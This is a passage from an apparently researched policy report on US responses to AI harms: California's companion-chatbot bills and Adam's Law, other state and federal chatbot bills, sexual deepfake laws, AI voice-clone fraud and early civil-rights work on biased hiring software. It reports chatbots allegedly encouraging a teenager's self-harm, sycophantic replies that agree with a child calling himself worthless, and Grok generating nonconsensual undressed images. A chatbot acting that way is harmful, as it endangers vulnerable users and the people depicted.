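AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or violence or engaging in sexual conversation. Newsom vetoed the bill, writing that it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of the technology.

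The dispute centers on the phrase "foreseeably capable". A language model generates each answer anew, and no developer can promise that it will never produce a harmful one. Even a careful company might therefore be able to comply only by shutting children out. Supporters of AB 1064 could reply that a product with that defect shouldn't be sold to children. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* blamed the veto on the industry and promised to return in 2026 with a stronger bill.

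Parents had therefore lost the bill they had asked for. Wolffe writes in *Following teen suicides, companion chatbots will need to refer CA users* that SB 243, which OpenAI praised, "wasn't the one" some of them had urged Newsom to approve. A dead child's parents and 153 others had got a hearing, a vote and a great deal of press for their bill, but Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, he promised to work with legislators on another bill the following year.

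### The ballot measure

Common Sense Media planned to put a measure directly to California's voters, and OpenAI planned a rival one. Common Sense Media's measure would have banned children from using some AI systems, while OpenAI's largely restated existing law, according to CalMatters (2026). Under both measures, the one with the most "yes" votes would win, so a milder proposal from a well-funded company could have cancelled a stricter one that voters had also approved.

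On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) presented itself as the author of the joint text, which called for age checks, parental controls and bans on simulated romance and on advertising aimed at children. According to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that Common Sense Media had credibility with parents and that trust mattered for the company's "societal license to be able to operate". Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, said he would use any strategy that got protections into law.

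Common Sense Media seems to have given up provisions including a right for families to sue as part of the compromise, according to a report republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. More than two dozen organisations asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure. They objected that it defined harm too narrowly and restricted families' claims, according to Decrypt. One critic told LAist that it would be hard to respond to new dangers because any later change would need a two-thirds vote of the legislature. Padilla also opposed writing such detailed rules into the state constitution.

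Common Sense Media and OpenAI put the measure on hold, but it still shaped the law that followed. The Assembly committee said the 2026 bills, SB 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill, built on the measure's framework of age checks, risk assessments, content limits, privacy rules and audits. OpenAI had helped negotiate that framework before legislators held their first hearing on SB 1119.

### How SB 1119 became Adam's Law

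Legislators restored the families' right to sue and added many other provisions. SB 1119 sets default time limits of one hour per session and two hours a day. Operators that admit children must assess each new chatbot's risks before release and take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of output, such as encouraging disordered eating, claiming to be conscious or discouraging a child from telling an adult about a health concern. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the full text.

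SB 1119 fell between the two bills of 2025, AB 1064 and SB 243. AB 1064 based its rules on what a chatbot was capable of doing, while SB 1119 mostly requires the company to take reasonable care. SB 243 protected children when the company knew they were minors, but SB 1119 requires the company to determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for children.

The bill changed considerably over the summer:

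| | Bill as of 25 June 2026 | Adam's Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory of past chats** | Chats deleted within 48 hours unless a parent agrees to memory | Memory off by default, but 16- and 17-year-olds can have it if the company adds guardrails |
| **Warning a parent** | Notice within 12 hours of a substantial risk of harm, if the accounts are linked | For an imminent threat, notify a linked parent or give the child direct access to a crisis line |
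| **Flattery** | No "excessively sycophantic" replies | Reasonable measures against praise out of proportion to the context |
| **Simulated romance** | Not on the list of forbidden outputs | Reasonable measures against it |
| **Families' lawsuits** | Any violation that causes actual harm, with punitive damages | Only some duties, with a higher bar for emotional harm and no mention of punitive damages |
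| **Audits** | Every year, with full reports to the attorney general | First by 2029, then every two years, with a summary to the attorney general |
| **Companies that bar children** | Covered | Exempt from most duties |

News reports and the authors' own publicity simplified the rule on warning parents. Lecher wrote that a company must alert parents if its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Under the final text, a company that detects an imminent threat can choose to connect the child to a helpline instead. It has a firmer duty to tell a parent, where practicable, after it learns that the child has seriously self-harmed or died.

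Several of the changes match what companies had asked for. OpenAI wanted to keep ChatGPT's memory. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, O'Leary (2026) endorsed SB 1119 for the company and praised legislators for trying to preserve "responsible uses" of memory. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce had called the definition of "sycophantic" subjective and asked for a list of identifiable conduct. Anthropic, which does not allow users under 18, negotiated its way out of the bill, according to Forlini (2026) in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*. However, the statute still requires companies that bar minors to check users' ages and explain publicly how they do so.

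Other changes came from the bill's supporters. Oakland Privacy, a civil-liberties group that wanted a stronger bill, had suggested audits every two years. CFT, a teachers' union, had asked for a ban on chatbots that simulate intimacy or friendship with children. Legislators partly met the union's request with the item on romance and others on claiming a special relationship and encouraging emotional reliance. So not all of the summer's amendments weakened the bill.

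The source of the amendment narrowing families' lawsuits is harder to trace. Legislators made the change on Friday 28 August, three days before the final vote. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, citing Politico, reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to speak to Newsom about the bill that week. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men spoke, and Gizmodo could not establish whether Altman had influenced the amendments. Business groups had also attacked the bill's liability rules as excessively punitive, so the change could have come from several sources.

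OpenAI endorsed the bill on 31 August, shortly before it passed. A year earlier the company had favoured a federal moratorium on state AI laws. Forlini's sources described moments of "intense negotiation" between the company and the bill's authors, and an OpenAI spokesperson said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon had been "equally involved". OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August, and O'Leary listed parental controls, age prediction and a ban on romantic engagement among the protections it already had. A law that requires such features means less new work for OpenAI than for a rival that has not built them.

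The law is a compromise, but its enforcement provisions still have force. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. An intentional violation that affected 10,000 children could cost a company $150 million, while California's law on catastrophic risk caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The law also makes it easier for other families to bring a case. If a company learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years. The Raines' case depended on such records.

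Adam's Law leaves families worse off than SB 243 did in one respect. It repeals SB 243's special duties towards known minors, along with the $1,000 minimum that a family could claim when a company broke one of those duties. Under Adam's Law, a family has to prove actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

The repeal takes effect on 1 January 2027, as an ordinary California statute does, but most of the new duties don't begin until 1 July. Read literally, the text also leaves a six-month gap in which no California chatbot law requires companies to guard against sexually explicit images or remind children to take breaks. The duty to maintain a suicide-prevention protocol continues throughout.

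The Assembly committee called Adam's Law (SB 1119) "author-sponsored" in July, meaning that the legislators had put it forward themselves, although Wiener's later article named Common Sense Media as its sponsor. Bauer-Kahan, Padilla and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks controlled the text, and advocates and companies competed to persuade them. The Raines contributed in a different way. Once the bill carried Adam's name and Newsom had promised to sign something, the legislators had a strong reason to finish and the companies had little leverage to stop them.

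### How the laws spread

Washington and Oregon passed chatbot laws in March 2026. Nebraska and Idaho did the same in April, and Idaho's text closely followed Nebraska's. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes much the same core requirements in all four: telling users they are talking to AI, responding to signs of suicidal thinking and giving minors extra protection. Oregon lets individuals sue for $1,000 per violation.

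Accounts of the cases spread between states along with the bill texts. Tulfo and Liu report that lawsuits over children's deaths helped to spur the wave of bills. Lisa Callan, who introduced Washington's law, told them, "Lives are being lost, so we have to act." The lawsuits' influence is plausible, but states also copy one another, and a legislator who already has a model text needs much less persuading. By June, MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) described an emerging consensus among the states.

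Copying laws also spreads their exemptions. According to MultiState, most of the laws exclude systems whose primary purpose is not companionship, such as virtual assistants and business tools. California's definition is broader. The Assembly committee took it to include general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini when they behave like companions, which TechNet complained about. ChatGPT, the product in the Raine case, is a general-purpose assistant, so depending on how courts read the exemptions, some of the laws that followed Adam's death may not cover the kind of product his parents blame for it.

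In *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, an investigation for NPR, McQue (2026) reported that Google was helping to draft state rules while pushing for loopholes. McQue also reported that technology companies were seeking wording that would exempt some of their key products. Google's *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America* lists the company's preferences for federal law, including disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient, a ban on gamified rewards and a "pause-and-direct" procedure for questions about self-harm.

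Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined closely similar state bills and found another way to narrow them. Hawaii's bill would have applied its disclosure rules for children only if a company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user was a minor. Some advocates argued that a company could then avoid the rules by not asking users their age. Hawaii's legislature sent a chatbot bill to its governor in June, and Arizona's governor vetoed one the same month.

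Some campaigners came to distrust the sympathy they received. One of them, writing as slowtechrevolution, complained in *When “Child Safety” Protects Big Tech Instead* that legislators listen to bereaved parents, express shock, and then do nothing or pass bills that suit the industry. The writer had watched state senators joking with Google lobbyists after a hearing. This is one person's account, but it fits the evidence from California, where parents found it easier to get legislators to act than to control what the legislators did.

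The advocates' wording had its clearest success in New York. The state's bill, S9051B, built on the language of AB 1064, the California bill that Newsom had vetoed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, during her re-election campaign. Among other things, it bars a chatbot from suggesting to a child that it has emotions or a real relationship with the child, and from encouraging secrecy. Levy reported that Steyer called it "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country". Unlike Adam's Law, it relies on the attorney general, not families, to sue.

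Meanwhile, state attorneys general sued without waiting for new statutes. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, partly over a mass shooting in which the gunman had allegedly consulted ChatGPT. Eight states sued the company in October, alleging that it had harmed children and deceived adults. If they win under ordinary consumer-protection laws, courts will have imposed duties that no legislature had written into law.

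### Why Congress had not followed

Congress heard from the parents before most state legislatures did. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act in April 2026. The bill would ban AI companions designed to simulate relationships with minors, require age verification and make it a crime to offer minors chatbots that produce sexually explicit content. By June, the full Senate had not scheduled a vote.

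By then it was competing with other bills. In April, Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced the CHATBOT Act, which would require companies to offer "family accounts" that let parents control how their children use chatbots. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) called the act an early test of whether Congress could write rules that survive a free-speech challenge, since courts had blocked many state laws on children's online safety. Another bill would stop companies from training AI on minors' personal data. A legislator who wanted to help could support any one of these bills without helping to pass the others.

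The House came closest to a law when it passed the KIDS Act, a package on children's online safety, by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June. The package includes parental controls for chatbots, but most of it concerns social media and other platforms, and those parts drew opposition. It would require platforms to have "reasonable policies" against certain harms, whereas supporters of a rival Senate bill want a "duty of care", a stronger obligation to prevent harms such as eating disorders and depression. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported that Blumenthal and two other senators who favour strict rules opposed the package.

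The lawsuits help explain their position. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, argued that the House bill would shield social media companies in court. A company that had met a weak federal standard could tell a jury that it had done what Congress asked. Parents with cases pending, or hoping to bring one, could reasonably prefer no federal law to a weak one. In a state capital like Sacramento, the advocates could accept a compromise and come back the next year, as they did after SB 243, but a weak act of Congress might be much harder to revisit.

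Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) suggested in March that the growing number of lawsuits could push Congress to set national standards. Congress had not done so by late October, when Levy described it as doing little to regulate AI. The parents' approach seems to work best where one party controls the legislature, a few committed members can carry a bill and a governor has publicly promised to sign one.

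### Objections, and the replies to them

Free-speech groups object to laws that tell companies how to design the services people use to communicate. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression opposed the KIDS Act on these grounds, arguing that government can pursue people who cause harm online but cannot redesign the systems through which people speak. For chatbots, the legal question is whose speech is at stake. The Assembly committee drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion in a 2024 Supreme Court case that constitutional protection may weaken as an algorithm's choices become less closely tied to a human's. That reasoning could apply to the replies Adam received, which nobody at OpenAI wrote.

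But the committee also quoted scholars who think a model's output might express its makers' views if a small group had carefully shaped it. Users also have rights, including a right to receive information, and it is unclear how far children's rights extend to machine-generated text. EPIC responds that chatbots "are products, not people", and that a company should be responsible for one as it would be for a charger that starts a fire. That argument works well for a chatbot that encourages self-harm, but it is weaker when applied to the expression of opinions, which New York's law also restricts when the user is a child.

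Age checks raise a separate worry, because a company can't identify children without also checking adults. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation predicted that the KIDS Act would push platforms towards using driving licences, passports and facial scans. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (2026), he also objected to the Cruz–Schatz bill because it would impose a single federal answer to questions that families settle differently.

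California relies on devices to tell apps a user's age. A parent sets the child's age bracket once, and the phone or computer passes it to apps without identifying anyone. Some critics want a similar system. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, proposes an opt-in "child flag" on devices as the alternative to checking everyone's age. But in California, a company that chooses not to determine ages must apply the children's protections to all users, so an adult could face the two-hour daily limit until the company actually knows that they are an adult.

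Ambrose also opposes time limits in law and warns against unfairly blaming flattery. Ambrose argues that legislators are reusing ideas from social media that don't suit chatbots. A teenager may spend two hours with a chatbot on homework, for example. OpenAI likewise insisted that AI is not social media. Advocates reply that flattery is part of the product's design. A model trained to please its users may agree with a child who says that he is worthless, when he needs someone to disagree. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, a supporter of SB 1119, called this sycophancy a "curated design choice".

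The most practical objection is that the wording is vague. The Future of Privacy Forum raised it against New York's law. In California, the Chamber of Commerce complained that children differ so much that no company could predict what would cause severe emotional harm to "a reasonable child", but the phrase stayed in the final statute. The committee defended the bill by saying it mostly covers things an adult could be held criminally or civilly liable for saying to a child. That is true of sexual messages and encouraging suicide, but not of excessive praise or telling a 17-year-old that the chatbot understands her. Judges are most likely to have difficulty with the provisions covering these last two.

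## How did victims of sexual deepfakes and victims of AI-aided fraud fare?

In October 2023, boys at one high school in Texas and another in New Jersey used AI to make fake nude pictures of girls they knew. Nineteen months later, a federal law made it a crime to publish such pictures and gave platforms a year before they had to start removing them within 48 hours.

Victims of AI-aided fraud had appeared before Congress first. In June 2023 an Arizona mother, Jennifer DeStefano, told senators about a ransom call in which she heard what sounded like her 15-year-old daughter sobbing. Her daughter was safe, and DeStefano believed the caller had cloned the girl's voice. Congress has not passed a comparable law against that kind of fraud.

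Victims in both groups were identifiable people, as the bereaved parents were. The most likely reasons for the difference are that fraud was already a crime and that Congress could require companies to remove sexual deepfakes, which the companies barely objected to.

### Two girls and a federal law

Elliston Berry was 14 when a classmate in Aledo, Texas, used an app to turn ordinary photographs of her and her friends into sexual deepfakes, which he spread on Snapchat. Francesca Mani, also 14, learned that boys at Westfield High School in New Jersey had done much the same to her and other girls. Mani and her mother, Dorota, complained that the boys faced hardly any consequences. Berry and her mother, Anna McAdams, spent months asking Snapchat to take the pictures down. Snapchat did so only after the office of their senator, Ted Cruz, intervened.

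The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced in June 2024, addressed both complaints. The act criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of someone, real or fake, without their consent. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. The act also requires platforms to remove the images on request.

The Senate passed the bill in December 2024. House leaders then put it into a large year-end spending package, which collapsed, and the bill expired when that Congress ended. In 2025 it gained a powerful supporter, Melania Trump. Berry and Mani spoke beside her at the Capitol in March, and Berry attended the president's address to Congress the next evening. The Senate had already passed the bill again without a recorded vote, and the House followed in April by 409 votes to 2. Donald Trump signed it on 19 May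 2025. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), an analysis for privacy professionals, calls this "a resounding demonstration of bipartisan cooperation".

The girls' campaign alone doesn't explain that margin, since they had been just as persuasive in 2024. The president's wife also made the bill a priority, and Meta, Google and Snap, which owns Snapchat, endorsed it. The companies already removed a lot of sexual material under their own rules, so the new duty meant doing this faster.

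States had started earlier. California gave people depicted in deepfake pornography a right to sue in 2019, when most of the targets were celebrities. Free image generators then made schoolchildren targets too. *SB 1111* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, describes a middle school where fake nudes of 16 eighth-grade pupils circulated in February 2024. That August, San Francisco's city attorney sued 16 "nudification" websites, which generate a nude picture from a clothed one. Some of the most popular sites had drawn more than 200 million visits in six months. The suit treats the sites' alleged violations of the 2019 law as an unlawful business practice, so the city did not need a new statute to sue.

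California kept adding laws. A 2024 act made it a crime to create and distribute a convincing sexual deepfake that causes the person depicted serious emotional distress, according to THE Journal's *California Governor Signs Off on AI Content Safeguard Laws* (2024). Another 2024 act put duties on social media platforms, and a 2025 act extended the right to sue to cover nudification websites. New Jersey passed its own criminal law in April 2025, after the Manis lobbied for it. By October 2026, 48 states had laws on sexual deepfakes, according to *Deepfake Nudes* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face-recognition software.

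### Enforcing the 48 hours

The removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026 and covers sites and apps that host users' posts. They must give people a way to report an intimate image, and must remove it and any identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, as Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect* (2026) explains. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, enforces the duty. It can seek $53,088 for each violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

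Violations of the Take It Down Act are unusually easy to prove. Reed Smith's *Covered platforms are you ready to take it down*, a law firm's guide, points out that the FTC can check whether a site has posted the required notice just by looking at it. A victim can establish a violation by showing that they made a valid request and that the picture was still up after two days, without anyone having to find out who made it.

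The FTC wrote to large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, before the deadline. The day after the deadline, it sent warning letters to a dozen websites (Newsroom America, 2026). In September, the FTC was still asking victims to report platforms that had ignored them (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). Those reports matter because the Act gives victims no right to sue.

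In June 2026 the Justice Department seized websites that had published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). A seizure takes a site offline even when the authorities cannot reach its owner, though the owner can open another.

### Grok, and a right to sue that stalled

In the first weeks of 2026, users of X asked Grok, the site's built-in chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, to undress women and children in ordinary photographs. The results appeared publicly on the site. The Act's removal duty would not take effect for another four months. Even then, it would have applied to only some of the pictures, because many showed people in bathing suits and the Act covers only nudity and sexual conduct.

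The Senate passed a second deepfake bill, the DEFIANCE Act, on 13 January, during the scandal. It would let victims sue for themselves. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a guide to where members of Congress stand, sets out its terms. A person shown in a sexual deepfake could sue anyone who knowingly made or shared it without consent, or who requested and received it. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the image was tied to stalking, harassment or sexual assault. Victims would have ten years to sue and could use a pseudonym, which matters to those who don't want a court case to spread the image further.

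The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill in 2024, but the House let it lapse and seemed to be doing the same with the new one. Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, returned to the Capitol on 17 November to ask for a vote, saying, "The laws aren't protecting us" (CBS News, *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*, 2026). If the House doesn't vote before this Congress ends in January, supporters will have to start over.

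One explanation is partisan. The bill's best-known champion in the House is Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat who has herself been a target of sexual deepfakes. Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) relays a report that Republican leaders held the bill back to deny her a victory before a possible presidential campaign. The report relies on unnamed sources, so it is weak evidence, but a partisan motive would fit the contrast with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which had a Republican author and the support of the president's wife. Although Hilton and Ocasio-Cortez are about as identifiable as victims can be, their bill had got no further than the Senate.

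Other governments responded to Grok by regulating the tools. British ministers brought into force an offence of creating such images without consent, and used a crime bill to outlaw nudification tools. In May 2026, European Union negotiators agreed to expand the AI Act's prohibited practices to include AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. Minnesota also banned nudification technology, and xAI sued in July to overturn the ban.

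### The free-speech objection

Digital-rights groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, accepted that victims needed help but opposed the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty. Under American copyright law, someone whose post is removed after a complaint can file a counter-notice, and a person who knowingly makes a false complaint can be liable for it. The Act has neither safeguard. A platform risks a fine of $53,088 for wrongly leaving a picture up but no penalty for wrongly taking one down, so a cautious company will remove lawful pictures too. Critics also worried about who would file complaints. Trump told Congress in 2025 that he was "going to use that bill for myself".

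Supporters reply that a person requesting removal must sign the request and state in good faith that the image was published without consent. They also argue that removal must be fast, because a fake nude can spread through a school in an afternoon, and a careful review that ends a week later does little to help the girl depicted. This seems right for the typical case, a nude image of a private person, where the public loses almost nothing if a platform removes an image by mistake. It is less convincing for satire or news about politicians, and a simple counter-notice could have reduced the risk of wrongful removal without making victims wait.

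The DEFIANCE Act avoids most of this trouble because a court, with both sides present, decides whether the image is unlawful. *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, a campaign page from Fight for the Future, another digital-rights group, supports the bill as compatible with free speech and links to an endorsement from the Center for Democracy & Technology. Some of the groups most worried about the enacted law therefore want Congress to pass the stalled DEFIANCE Act.

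Bans on tools raise the hardest constitutional questions. Masnick (2026), who runs the technology blog Techdirt, thinks people should shun nudification apps and Grok, but calls Minnesota's law "ridiculously overbroad" and expects xAI to have a good case. The maker of a photo editor may be unable to guarantee that nobody will misuse it. The California chatbot bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 raised a similar problem.

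### Cloned voices and missing figures

Voice-cloning software can copy a person's voice from a recording, sometimes only seconds long, and make it say anything. In a typical "distress" scam, a grandparent hears what sounds like a grandchild crying about an arrest or a car crash, and a second caller, posing as a lawyer, asks for immediate payment. Other scammers imitate a company's boss to get an employee to send money. In early 2024 a multinational lost $25.6 million in Hong Kong after a video conference in which every participant except the victim was fake, according to the Assembly committee.

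Consumers reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud of all kinds in 2025, up from about $12 billion the year before, according to the FTC's testimony to a congressional committee, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints about internet crime, puts losses at $20.9 billion. These totals shouldn't be added together, because the FTC's database includes reports from the FBI.

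The FBI recorded an AI connection in 22,364 complaints, with losses of $893 million:

| Type of crime | AI-related losses, 2025 | All losses, 2025 | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Investment fraud** | $632 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
| **Fake business emails** | $30 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| **Fake technical support** | $19 million | $2.13 billion | 0.9% |
| **Romance and distress scams** | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
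| **Posing as government** | $7 million | $798 million | 0.9% |
| **All internet crime** | $893 million | $20.88 billion | 4.3% |

Distress scams, the kind DeStefano described, cost victims just over $5 million, about 0.5 per cent of the recorded losses from AI-aided fraud. Most of the recorded losses came from investment fraud, where criminals use AI to hold thousands of conversations at once or to fake a celebrity's endorsement.

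The true figures are almost certainly higher. A complaint gets an AI label only if something in it points to AI, and victims don't recognise a successful clone as fake. The FBI warns that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. The FTC also cites research which found that only 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. It estimates that fraud of every kind may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, but nobody knows AI's share of that. The FBI's tables for older victims have no AI category for 2023 or 2024, so campaigners can't use them to show a trend, and they have no other official series to cite when telling legislators that AI fraud has grown.

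### What fraud victims got

The quickest response came after robocalls with a fake Joe Biden voice went to between 5,000 and 20,000 people in New Hampshire in January 2024, telling them not to vote in the state's primary. Within three weeks the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an AI-generated voice is an "artificial" voice under a 1991 law on robocalls. Callers therefore need consent to use one, and people who receive illegal calls can sue for at least $500 per call. The commission later fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million. The ruling usefully removed doubt about whether the existing law covered AI voices, but it mainly restrains callers who have something to lose, because gangs already committing fraud won't ask for consent.

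The FTC's rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies took effect in April 2024 and made it easier to win refunds and penalties in court. It did not cover scammers who use AI to pose as a victim's grandchild. The FTC proposed to extend the rule to the impersonation of individuals, and to companies that supply the tools when they have reason to know of the fraud. It was still taking submissions on the proposal in December 2024, according to its *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024). In September 2026 the rule still had its original name, which suggests that the extension to individuals had not gone through.

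That month the FTC (2026) asked the public about a different extension, to cover platforms that help spread impersonation scams. In its notice, quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026), the FTC observes that platforms profit from optimising advertisements "regardless of whether the third parties are legitimate". A duty on platforms would be a much bigger change than another ban aimed at scammers, but the FTC is at the first step. The original rule took effect 27 months after that step. At the same pace, a rule for platforms would take effect around the end of 2028.

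Consumer groups also wanted AI companies to do more. Consumer Reports tested six free or low-cost voice-cloning products and found that four had no effective check that the person being copied had agreed. In *California Governor signs key artificial intelligence transparency bill into law*, it welcomed a state law meant to help people identify AI-generated media. Labelling helps people who watch a video online but does little for someone panicked by a fraudulent phone call.

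AARP, which represents Americans over 50 and has tens of millions of members, focused on another part of the crime. In AARP's (2026) article on the FBI's figures, its request to lawmakers was about cryptocurrency kiosks, the machines that turn cash into digital money that is hard to recover. People over 60 lost $257 million through kiosks in 2025, less than the $352 million they lost in complaints linked to AI. But a kiosk has an owner and sits in a shop, and a state can limit how much it accepts in a day.

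California passed a law on AI impersonation, SB 1111, in September 2026. It clarifies that the state's existing crimes of false impersonation cover a "digital replica", a realistic computer-generated copy of someone's voice or likeness. It also extends the right to control commercial use of one's likeness, which matters to performers. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents the measure as "going after fraudsters", including those who make explicit deepfakes.

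SB 1111 benefited fraud victims, but its backers came mostly from outside the campaign against fraud and were concerned with sexual images and likeness rights. Paris Hilton's company, 11:11 Media, sponsored the bill. In April its only two supporters on record were a technology-policy group and RAINN, an organisation against sexual violence, according to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *SB 1111* (2026). The actors' union and the state labour federation had joined by June.

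### Why the outcomes differed

Shame affects both groups, so it doesn't easily explain why they fared differently. The FBI reports that shame and fear often stop victims of sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images, from asking for help. It still received more than 75,000 submissions about the crime in 2025. Under-reporting can't have hidden fraud from Congress either, since reported losses alone exceed $15 billion. Shame may have more effect on who is willing to campaign. Berry and Mani had done nothing except appear in a photograph, while a person who wired her savings to a stranger may blame herself and may expect others to blame her too. DeStefano paid nothing, and neither did Gary Schildhorn, a lawyer who told senators in 2023 how a fake call from his son had almost fooled him. People who escaped in time may find it easier to testify than people who paid, though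 two witnesses are weak evidence for this.

The victims' ages don't fully explain the difference in outcomes either. Schneider and Ingram's theory predicts sympathy for schoolgirls, but older Americans are also well regarded, vote in large numbers and have a far larger organisation than any group of deepfake victims. Olson would have expected older Americans to do better. AARP is influential, but it had little reason to focus on AI when more than 95 per cent of older people's recorded losses were not labelled as AI-related.

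The state of the law before AI explains more. Someone who steals by telephone or online can already face up to 20 years in prison for wire fraud, whether the voice was real or fake. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, a bipartisan House bill of November 2025, proposed a heavier penalty, but the victim's practical problem is still that nobody catches the thief. With sexual deepfakes of adults, there was often no federal offence to charge. Congress could fill that gap with one short statute and truthfully claim to have done something new.

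Victims of sexual deepfakes also benefited from having offenders and companies within reach of American law. The boys in Aledo and Westfield were classmates of their victims, and the companies that host such pictures have American offices. Much investment fraud, however, comes from criminal groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked workers. The FTC told Congress that the threat of a civil suit won't always deter people who are willing to commit crimes, that gathering evidence abroad is slow and expensive, and that many foreign courts refuse to enforce civil penalties. It has therefore gone after American companies that help foreign swindlers, such as payment processors and internet telephone services. But foreign offenders can't fully explain the difference, because nudification sites can be just as anonymous, and Congress got around that problem by putting the duty on platforms.

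For fraud, Congress would have to choose which industry to burden. A telephone company carried the call, a platform may have shown the advertisement, an AI developer supplied the voice and a bank sent the money, and each can argue that another was better placed to stop the crime. California's experience with SB 1111 suggests how much that choice matters. An earlier version, SB 11, would also have required sellers of AI replica tools to warn customers that misuse could bring legal liability. It passed the Assembly 79 to 0 and the Senate 37 to 0 in 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB11*, but Newsom vetoed it over the warning, which was about the lightest duty a legislature could put on AI companies. SB 1111, the 2026 bill, left the warning out, faced no known opposition in April and became law.

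Cost to industry fits the fraud record well, though it doesn't explain why the DEFIANCE Act, which targets the people who make and share deepfakes, has stalled. In October 2024, Britain began requiring banks to refund most victims whom criminals trick into sending a payment, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. American banks generally have no such duty if the customer made the transfer herself.

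## What did civil-rights groups win against biased AI, and how much of it lasted?

Discrimination was illegal long before AI, but civil-rights groups wanted new laws because the old ones depend on someone complaining, and people seldom find out when software treats them unfairly. Between 2021 and 2024, New York City, Illinois and Colorado each passed a law on biased AI. By December 2026, New York City's law was in force, but nobody could tell how many employers obeyed it. Colorado had repealed the core of its law before it took effect. The Illinois law, the least ambitious of the three, was intact.

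### One refusal among thousands

Suppose 1,000 white people and 500 Black people apply to a company whose software decides which applications a recruiter reads. The software passes on 300 of the white applicants (30 per cent) and 105 of the Black applicants (21 per cent). Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives the "impact ratio":

0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70

Under the four-fifths rule, American federal agencies generally treat it as evidence that a hiring method harms a group if the group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the group selected most often. This is a rule of thumb, and an employer whose test falls below that threshold may still be able to defend it if it measures something the job requires.

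The software rejected 395 Black applicants. At the white applicants' rate, 150 Black applicants would have got through, so 45 of those rejected lost a chance and the other 350 would have failed anyway. Nothing shows which group any one of them is in. A rejected applicant knows only that a company turned her down, and to see the disparity she would need the race and result of every other applicant.

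People sometimes catch a crude rule. The tutoring company iTutorGroup used software that rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant exposed it by reapplying with a later date of birth and getting an interview. In 2023 the company settled for $365,000 with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists the case among employment disputes over algorithms. Most screening software weighs many factors at once, so a second application would reveal very little.

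### The groups and their demands

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed lawsuits and complaints. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 200 national organisations, lobbied Congress. Color of Change, which runs online campaigns for racial justice, pressed technology companies to allow outside audits of their effect on civil rights.

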